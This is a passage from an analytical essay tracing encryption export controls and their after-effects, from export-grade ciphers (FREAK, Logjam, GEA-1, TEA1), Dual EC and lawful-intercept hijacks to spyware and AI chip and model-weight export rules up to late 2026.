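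### Who gained from the settlement

Most accounts treat the relaxation as a victory for privacy, and Kehl and colleagues also credit it with helping the internet economy grow. Whittaker accepts that it was a win, and that a standard cipher with a government back door would have been worse. But she argues that the relaxation mainly benefited companies that profit from watching their users.

Whittaker's argument starts with online shops, which needed encryption so that customers could pay safely, and with the Clinton administration, which wanted American companies to dominate online commerce. In 1997 the White House published a framework that endorsed advertising as a way to pay for the internet and set no limits on the data that companies could collect. Two years later the government relaxed its encryption controls. It let companies decide where to use encryption, and they used it to protect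 payments and their own databases. Large email providers did not build in PGP or anything like it, which would have kept messages private from the providers themselves. Officials could then get the data they wanted from the companies. Whittaker concludes that the result of the 1990s was "to trade privacy for encryption".

Bernstein (2024) announced a blog post that October, *The sins of the 90s*, "questioning a puzzling claim about mass surveillance". According to an AI-generated summary of the post, he objects that Whittaker offers neither a mechanism nor evidence for the claim that freeing encryption enabled corporate surveillance. He argues that companies had collected data on people and shared it with governments long before the 1990s, and that Facebook became dominant while many of its connections were still unencrypted. He also thinks the claim is false and may discourage people from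 working against surveillance by other means, such as laws, transparency and less centralised technology.

Whittaker and Bernstein disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Whittaker does not say that the government should have kept the controls and Bernstein does not say that encryption was enough to secure privacy. They disagree about cause, and Bernstein's argument is stronger. Advertising companies need to collect data, and they can do that over encrypted or unencrypted connections. Payment was the part of online commerce that depended on encryption, and officials had already made concessions for banks before September 1999. Kehl and colleagues note that eBay, PayPal and Amazon all started within five years of Clipper's failure, but the export limits were still in force when they started.

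Whittaker is more convincing about what the campaign left undone. The coalition that defeated the controls focused on what governments could do to private messages, and its industry members had no reason to ask for limits on their own use of data. If companies gained from that omission, it was because a control ended and no privacy law replaced it. They did not capture the export rule, which by 2000 required paperwork and gave them little benefit.

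## Weakened ciphers and built-in wiretaps after the policy changed, 2000 to 2026

The January 2000 rule let American companies sell strong encryption abroad, but it did not require anyone to remove weak encryption. Web servers, mobile phones and police radios kept weak options that engineers had added to satisfy export officials, and researchers were still breaking those options in 2015, 2021 and 2023. Meanwhile, telephone networks acquired wiretapping functions, in many countries because the law required them, and intruders used those functions too.

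### Export-grade code on the web

Browsers and web servers set up secure connections with a protocol now called TLS, which Netscape first designed in the 1990s as SSL. The browser sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the server picks one. Netscape designed it this way so that one American server could serve both strong domestic browsers and weak export ones. The export options used public keys of at most 512 bits, the same limit as in the 40-bit deal of 1992. By 2015 modern browsers no longer listed these options, and most engineers thought hardly any servers still accepted them.

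That year Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *A Messy State of the Union*, described an attack soon known as FREAK. It concerned RSA, a cipher whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product, meaning split it back into the two primes, can work out the private key. The attack worked as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
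2. An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a wireless network in a café, changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it, so the browser can tell that the key is genuine.
4. The browser ought to reject a key it never asked for. Because of a bug in two widely used pieces of software, OpenSSL and Apple's SecureTransport, it accepts the key.
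5. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret that the browser sends, and can then read or change everything on the connection.

Factoring an export key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computer time, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). That was too slow to do while a web page loaded, but many servers created one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted. An attacker could factor that key once and then break connections for days.

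Scans found that 36.7 per cent of 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Most seem to have been on content distribution networks, companies that host copies of other people's sites. The sites that accepted it included those of the White House, the tax authorities and NSA, and the researchers demonstrated the attack by showing a doctored version of NSA's page. An outside company hosted that page, so they had not broken into NSA's own machines. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible but are not evidence that anyone carried one out.

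FREAK can fairly be blamed on a programming mistake rather than on the export rules. But Logjam, a similar attack that researchers published a few months later, worked against browsers with no such bug. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the browser and server agree on a large prime number, each combines it with its own secret, and the two exchange the results. To find the shared key, an eavesdropper has to solve a hard problem called a discrete logarithm. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits.

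The server signed its prime but not the name of the cipher it had chosen. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export version and pass its signed reply to the browser as the normal version. Adrian noted in a 2016 talk, *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, that the browser could not distinguish the two.

Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did this for the two most common 512-bit primes, one of which was built into the Apache web server's code. Each prime took about a week, including five days for the longest step, which ran on a cluster of 36 computers. After that they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds, and they kept Firefox connected for that long by sending it harmless warning messages that reset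 its timer. About 45,000 of the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable (8.4 per cent), as were 3.4 per cent of all servers with trusted certificates. More than 92 per cent of the vulnerable servers used one of the two primes.

Officials had set the 512-bit limit so that American intelligence could read foreign traffic, at a time when few others had the computing power to do so. But anyone with enough computing power could exploit the same weakness, and by 2015 breaking a 512-bit key cost about as much as a pair of shoes. The weakness was fairly easy to remove once people knew about it. Browser makers stopped accepting short keys, server operators turned off the old options, and automatic updates distributed many of the fixes.

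### A phone cipher and a police radio

Other weakened ciphers were harder to remove because manufacturers had built them into equipment and kept the designs secret. The two examples below came from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry body that writes technical standards.

| | GEA-1 | TEA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | Early mobile internet | Professional two-way radio |
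| Designed | 1998 | 1996 to 1997 |
| Advertised key | 64 bits | 80 bits |
| Effective key | 40 bits | 32 bits |
| Work saved for an attacker | 16.8 million times | 281 trillion times |
| Public analysis | 2021 | 2023 |

GEA-1 encrypted data between a phone and the nearest base station on second-generation networks. It mixed the 64-bit key into three registers, small stores of bits that the cipher keeps shuffling to produce its output. Two of the registers together should have had nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that they had only 2⁴⁰. Because internet traffic begins with predictable headers, an eavesdropper could easily guess 65 bits of the message, then search those states and recover the key.

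Beierle and colleagues then generated a million similar designs at random, and none was nearly as weak. They compared the odds of such a weakness arising by chance to those of winning the German lottery twice in a row, according to *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), an announcement from their research centre, CASA.

This shows that the designers meant to weaken the cipher, but not why. Their 1998 report listed as a requirement that the cipher "should be generally exportable" and concluded that it would be under European rules. France, whose rules were among the strictest, had that year relaxed them for using and importing ciphers that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ tries. The match with GEA-1's strength suggests a motive but doesn't prove it, since the same French decree freed ordinary mobile phones from authorisation anyway, though not the export of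 the base stations they connected to. An ETSI spokesperson later confirmed that the organisation had followed export regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1", as TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* reported.

ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six models released between 2016 and 2018, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei and others, and all six still supported it. A survey of 100 network operators found none that used it, so the direct danger was small by then. But an attacker with a fake base station could replay an old login message to the phone, tell it to switch to GEA-1, and recover a key from an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher. Support for GEA-1 therefore endangered people who never used it, as support for weak ciphers had on the web. An industry certification scheme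 has required phones to pass a test for its absence only since January 2021.

TEA1 is a more serious case because people still relied on it. It is a cipher in TETRA, a 1995 radio standard used by police in much of the world and by ports, railways and power companies. ETSI assigned TEA2 to European emergency services, TEA3 to emergency services elsewhere, and TEA1 to everybody else. *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, a slide presentation (Meijer, 2023), labels TEA1 "readily exportable". Manufacturers could see the algorithms only after signing a secrecy agreement.

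Three Dutch researchers bought a Motorola radio, broke through its protections and extracted the ciphers. They found that TEA1 reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports a search of all 4.3 billion remaining keys in about 52 seconds on one graphics card. That is roughly 83 million keys a second, about the speed implied by the NSA deputy director's 1997 testimony to Congress about a $3 million Cray. A government with such a machine could probably have broken TEA1 in around a minute when the cipher was new. In response to claims that 32 bits had been enough at the time, the researchers' company also ran the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

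The evidence linking TEA1 to export rules comes from people who worked on it. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*, Cees Jansen, who helped develop the cipher at Philips, said the reduction was mandatory for export approval, part of ETSI's specification and plain to see in the code. Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* reports that Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, also said the group weakened the cipher as a condition of export. ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" because export regulations applied to all encryption.

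ETSI has a point about the word, since the people who approved the cipher knew about the cut. But customers had bought radios advertised as having an 80-bit key. American officials apparently knew the encryption was weaker than that. In a leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about a sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran, they described it as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Secrecy therefore favoured those with access to the specification. Meijer thinks the most capable foreign intelligence services probably had it, through theft or from manufacturers in their own countries.

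*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that pipelines, railways and electricity grids use TEA1 widely. Some of them send commands over it as well as conversation. Midnight Blue, which discovered the weakness, warns on its *TETRA:BURST* website that an attacker with the key could open circuit breakers in a substation or interfere with railway signalling messages. It has no hard evidence that anyone has done so, but a passive listener leaves no trace.

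A software patch can't fix TEA1 and keep it compatible with existing radios, because every radio on a network has to change cipher at once. ETSI released replacement ciphers in October 2022 and, after the Dutch work, decided to publish its secret ciphers. ETSI's *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2025) still included a part on TEA1, nearly three decades after Philips designed it.

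### A lock that somebody changed

Any attacker could exploit the weakness in the export ciphers, but NSA allegedly designed Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers, with a weakness that only NSA could use. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can compute the keys.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points you can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to compute *s* × Q, the output that outsiders may see, and *s* × P, the secret number for the next step. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q, they can multiply the output by *d* to get *d* × *s* × Q. This equals *s* × P, so it reveals the next secret number and everything after it. The generator leaves 16 bits off each output, so the attacker has to try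 up to 65,536 possibilities. Without *d*, the attack is out of reach, because computing *d* from P and Q is about as hard as breaking the encryption itself.

NIST published Dual EC as a federal standard in 2006, with points that NSA had supplied. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that it could contain a trapdoor, and documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 led to press reports that it did. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Nobody had announced Dual EC as a means of access, so unlike the export limits, it had no public reason and cannot be tested for repurposing in the usual way.

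*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) rates weaknesses partly by how well the person who plants one can limit who exploits it, even after it becomes public. Dual EC scored high because an outsider would need *d*, the secret number relating its two curve points, to exploit it. That assessment holds as long as the points stay the same.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to protect their traffic. Juniper had added Dual EC to the software in 2008 with its own value of Q, whose origin it did not explain. The software was supposed to run the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 someone broke in and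 replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. If the intruders chose the new Q so that they knew the matching *d*, which is the obvious reason to change it, they could decrypt any traffic they recorded from the affected firewalls. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only later.

The product already contained a back door, and the intruders took control of it by changing a single constant. In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had been responsible. This is the clearest known case of a rival taking over a hidden weakness. It is weaker evidence about designs that keep the access key in well-guarded hardware, although Juniper was a security company and still took three years to notice the change.

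### Wiretaps required by law

In the early 1990s telephone companies were moving to digital exchanges, and the FBI said publicly that it feared its agents would no longer be able to wiretap calls. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and call records and deliver them to the government. Congress excluded "information services", which at the time covered most of the internet, and did not require carriers to decrypt messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key. A carrier's employee had to switch on each interception, and could do so only with legal authority.

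In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, to apply CALEA to the internet. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, relying on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. The American Council on Education, whose member universities ran their own networks, challenged the order, but an appeals court upheld it in 2006 by two votes to one.

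This expanded the control's reach rather than repurposing it, since police were still asking for wiretaps with court orders. But Congress had excluded the internet from the law, and an agency narrowed that exclusion at the request of the departments that wanted the access. Officials had wide discretion over a vague term, and opponents could not easily stop them. Mahoney and Thelen would expect rules to be repurposed under these conditions.

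#### Athens

The first well-documented takeover of such equipment happened in Greece. Vodafone's Greek network ran on exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Ericsson sold the same software to operators in many countries, including those with wiretap laws. A 2003 upgrade included lawful interception functions, although Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing them. In 2004 intruders planted their own software in the exchanges. It switched on the interception functions directly, so the wiretaps left no records where an operator would normally look.

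The software copied the calls of about 100 people to a set of prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, and the mayor of Athens. The software ran from around the time of the Athens Olympics until March 2005, when customers' undelivered text messages led Ericsson to investigate. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence, but no court has established who did it. The absence of the management system made the software harder to notice, because nobody at Vodafone had a reason to watch a function that the company did not use.

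#### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 American newspapers reported that hackers working for the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American telephone and internet companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

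The last of these could be valuable to a foreign spy agency, because a list of wiretap targets may show which of its agents the FBI has found. Some commentary has gone further than the agencies, which did not say that the hackers had listened to politicians through the wiretap equipment itself. With that much access to the networks, the hackers may not have needed it. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine affected American carriers. In August 2025 the FBI said that the wider campaign had reached at least 200 American companies and 80 countries. Agencies in thirteen countries said in an accompanying advisory that the hackers had mostly used publicly known flaws in network equipment that nobody had fixed.

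After the break-ins, CISA advised officials and politicians at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of administration.

### The police case for interception

Police have good reasons to want this access, and the evidence of its usefulness is easier to count than for key escrow. American judges authorised 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, mostly in drug cases, and by the end of that year they had led to more than 4,700 arrests. Recorded conversations also show who gives orders in a criminal group, which seized drugs or bank records may not. A valid court order could be useless if the carrier cannot deliver the call. Police can also point out that Salt Typhoon got in through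 neglected routers, and would have taken call records from the carriers even if CALEA had never existed.

These figures show that wiretaps are valuable, but they don't measure the value of requiring every network to have a wiretap function ready. Police tapped telephones for decades before 1994, and nobody knows how many of the 2010 cases would have failed without the law. The built-in function also remains on networks where police seldom or never use it, as in Athens. I find the case for CALEA plausible for ordinary telephone calls, which carriers can hear anyway, and much weaker for systems whose operators have deliberately given up the ability to read what they carry. An attacker who reaches the wiretap function of a telephone exchange gets a convenient way to hear calls that already pass through it unencrypted, whereas an end-to-end encrypted service would have nothing readable to steal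 until somebody built the access.

### The demand for access returns

By 2014 the argument had moved to phones. Apple had begun to encrypt iPhones so that it could not open them itself, and the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that investigators with valid warrants were "going dark". In July 2015 fifteen security experts replied with the paper *Keys Under Doormats*. They included all eleven who had warned against key recovery in 1997, and they thought the risks had grown because much more of daily life now depended on computers.

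"Keys Under Doormats" repeated two of the 1997 objections to what officials were now calling exceptional access. It would mean giving up forward secrecy, and keeping the means of access in a few places would be dangerous. The paper also argued that exceptional access would make systems more complex, and that each new feature can interact with others to create flaws. It cited the Athens case and asked which governments would get access once an American company had shown that it could provide it.

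Their argument is strongest against schemes that store keys. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed instead that a messaging company silently add the police to a conversation as an extra participant. The encryption would stay intact and nobody would hold a store of keys. But the company's software would have to hide a participant from its users, so anyone who took over the company's servers could use the same feature. The approach also would not help police get into a locked phone.

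#### The San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, a locked, county-owned iPhone that might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue orders that help them do their work. Apple refused, arguing that the software would work on other phones too and that Congress had never required companies to do this.

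Comey said that the Bureau was not trying to set a precedent. But the Manhattan district attorney had 175 locked phones waiting, and the Justice Department was already seeking a similar order against Apple in a drug case in New York. A magistrate there refused the request two weeks after the California order. A day before the California hearing, the FBI asked for a delay, and a week later it announced that an outside party had opened the phone. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on the question.

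The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all of its technical units for help before going to court. One unit already knew a contractor who was close to a solution, and the head of another was unhappy that the solution ended the lawsuit. This supports the suspicion that some officials cared more about winning a court ruling than about getting into the phone, though the inspector general found that Comey had not misled Congress about what the FBI could do. The FBI also admitted that year that it had greatly overstated how many phones it could not open. It had reported nearly 7,800 for 2017, but press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

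#### The British notices

Britain had gone further by statute. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice that requires a company to maintain the ability to provide access to data. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists. Ministers have justified such powers mainly as a way to fight terrorism and child sexual abuse.

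Press reports in February 2025 said that the Home Office had served Apple with a notice the month before, demanding access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data so that Apple cannot read it. The notice reportedly covered customers worldwide. Apple did not build the access. That February it withdrew the setting from new British users and said that existing British users would have to turn it off. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, and the tribunal refused in April.

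American officials objected that the notice would expose Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had served a new notice in September asking for access to British users' backups, so it had apparently given up only part of the demand. At the end of 2025 Apple had not given the Home Office the access it had asked for, but it still did not offer Advanced Data Protection in Britain, so customers there had lost some of their protection. Legal challenges to the government's use of the power were still before the tribunal.

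## Export controls on hacking tools, AI chips and model weights, 2013 to 2026

While police looked for ways around encryption, many privacy campaigners were asking governments for a new export control. In 2011 Egyptian protesters who had stormed a state security building found an offer to sell FinFisher, European spyware that took over a target's computer. The next year the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab identified FinFisher in emails sent to Bahraini activists. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists already covered encryption, added an entry on "intrusion software" at Britain's suggestion. France proposed a companion entry on equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

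### What the 2013 entry covered

A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data on the device, or divert another program from its normal path to make it run instructions from outside.

The entry restricted the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, which in practice meant the console that a police force buys from a spyware company. It also restricted the know-how for developing intrusion software. It did not restrict the intrusion software itself, since every victim of an infection has a copy. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, an American law and policy site, that they had meant to cover products such as FinFisher but not the attack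 code that security researchers use.

Just Security's writers accepted that aim but doubted the wording achieved it. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks, and the testers' tools also deliver attack code and send it commands. The writers asked when a line of code was "specially designed" to install intrusion software rather than any other program. Encryption officials could count the bits in a key, but the new entry gave licensing officers no number to check, so they had to infer what a designer had intended.

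### The American draft and its repair

In May 2015 BIS proposed to apply the entry in the United States. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS also interpreted the know-how clause so broadly that a researcher might have needed a licence to explain to a foreign colleague how to exploit a new flaw. Under the deemed export rule, this applied even if they worked in the same office. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences.

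The draft could have made everyone less safe, because companies often learn about a flaw from a researcher abroad who sends working attack code as proof. BIS received more than 200 comments and shelved the draft. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text and brought industry security experts to the talks. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the loose wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control".

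BIS issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. Most exports need no licence. The rule mainly restricts sales to government customers in countries that raise security concerns, and sales to anyone when the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

The 2015 draft rule on hacking tools went well beyond the purpose of the control-list entry, but it never took effect, so nobody could repurpose it. The Commerce Department had asked for comments first, which it had not done with encryption in 1996. The companies that objected were also defending work they did every day. Even so, correcting the rule took more than six years.

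### Whether spyware sales fell

Nobody has a full count of spyware sales, so most of the evidence concerns individual companies. Germany says it has approved no exports of intrusion software since 2015. Yet in 2017 FinFisher's spyware turned up on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. German prosecutors searched the company's offices in 2020. It became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting without a licence. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company, a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after leaked emails showed that the company's customers included Sudan.

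The entry therefore gave European officials a way to act against companies in their own countries, but buyers could go elsewhere. Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the following years, came from NSO Group in Israel. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though its export law draws on the same lists. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that obtained commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. Sales probably moved to other countries more than they fell, although nobody can say how many there would have been without the entry.

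Israel's defence ministry had to approve each sale of NSO's Pegasus spyware. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had shifted towards Israel in United Nations votes after getting access to it. If so, a control meant to keep a weapon out of the wrong hands had also become a way to reward diplomatic support. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. This probably hurt the company more than the Wassenaar entry did.

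### Emerging technologies and the first AI rule

In 2018 Congress passed a permanent export statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which required the president to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and missing from the existing control lists. Its supporters wanted officials to act before rivals had a technology, because officials had usually listed one only after armies were using it.

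In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI, with examples such as computer vision and speech recognition. Most large software companies were working on some form of AI, and BIS did not turn the AI category into a general control.

Its first AI rule, in January 2020, was much narrower. It required a licence to send certain software for analysing satellite and drone images anywhere except Canada. A program fell under the rule only if it did all of the following:

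1. It had a graphical interface in which the user marked examples of an object, such as a type of vehicle.
2. It adjusted the examples to reduce differences in scale, colour or rotation.
3. It trained a neural network on them.
4. It used the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images.

A developer could avoid the rule by leaving out one of these features. BIS adopted the rule as a temporary listing while it sought agreement from other governments, and extended the listing more than once.

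### Export-grade chips

Chips suited export controls better than software did because nobody can copy a chip over the internet, only a few companies design the best ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers. These letters immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule. A general rule followed on 7 October. Officials said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out surveillance that violated human rights.

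The 2022 rule set one limit on a chip's computing speed and another on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limits on computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power than its best chips but had fast memory, making it useful for running already trained models.

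The 40-bit encryption limit had also led companies to design products around a numerical threshold. But Americans often ended up with the weakened browser because one download site served the whole world. Nvidia's American customers bought the full-strength chips, so the chip controls had little of the domestic effect that made the encryption rules useful to law enforcement.

### The Diffusion Rule

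In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies faced almost no restrictions. Most other countries faced caps on chip imports, which could rise if data centres met security standards or governments made agreements with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get no advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cap on American chips would therefore have largely determined how much computing power most other countries could have.

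The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also put model weights on the control list for the first time, in a new category called 4E091. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The category covered the private weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nobody could send such weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the allied countries could store them, in data centres with strict physical and computer security. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad.

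Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So were private models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little. In 1996 President Clinton had let officials ignore the availability of encryption products abroad, but BIS made public availability part of its definition of controlled weights. The control would have become narrower each time someone published a stronger open model.

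From the start, the rule was meant both to keep advanced AI from adversaries and to place most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Some companies could build beyond the caps only if they kept 75 per cent of their computing power in those countries. The rule's recorded reasons would therefore have given some support to a later official who used it for industrial policy.

#### What happened to it after May 2025

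Most of the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months after May 2025, when many accounts say the Trump administration rescinded it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF of the same press release that it had "initiated" one, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) noted. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished making a new one, and GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

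Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) called this state an "informal rescission". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent the White House a rule that it had linked to the formal rescission, then withdrew it two weeks later. BIS also had to confirm that older chip controls still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

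| Date | Step | Status of the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect, with most duties due from 15 May | In force |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce tells staff not to enforce it | In force on paper only |
| 26 February to 13 March 2026 | BIS submits a related final rule to the White House, then withdraws it | Unchanged |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO publishes its decision | Unchanged |
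| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that its 2023 licence requirement still covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Unchanged |
| 19 November 2026 | A new interim rule takes effect | Mostly rescinded, including the listing of model weights |

Model weights were a listed item for 22 months, but the Commerce Department never enforced the listing. In June 2026, while the listing was still in the regulations, the department restricted two of Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter.

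GAO also decided that the press release was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. By that argument, an agency could suspend any export rule, and presumably reinstate it, by instructing its own staff.

#### The November 2026 rule

When BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule, it kept one of the rule's licence exceptions and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

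Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule mostly works around that position by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply. The rule also covers data centres that change their customers after buying the chips.

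The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The NSA's influence over encryption licences in the 1990s, by contrast, took years of investigation to document. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies that the person is a Chinese agent, and the board reinstated him later that month.

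### Licences for a share of sales

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the rules. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation setting out the arrangement.

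That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for such chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the tariff would apply when they arrived in the United States for testing on their way to China.

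The tariff helped avoid two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. A company that needs the government's permission to sell is not in a strong position to refuse, which weakens any argument by supporters of the first deal that the companies agreed to share revenue voluntarily.

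The payments clearly repurposed the control. The recorded reason for the chip rules was to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons and surveillance, and a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful for those purposes. If the H20 was harmless, as Trump suggested when he called it obsolete, there was little security reason to require a licence. The key recovery bargain of 1996 had the same weakness, since a company's promise about future products did not change the program it was exporting. The president openly approved the new use of the chip controls, but Congress had not, and its ban on fees suggests it wanted to prevent something similar. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might want to refuse.

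Nvidia benefited, and Huang had lobbied the president in person. That meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the company acted deliberately and policy moved in its favour. The standard also requires policy to move away from the public interest. Whether it did depends on whether selling to China helps American security, and the administration and its critics disagree about this.

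### Controls as bargaining material

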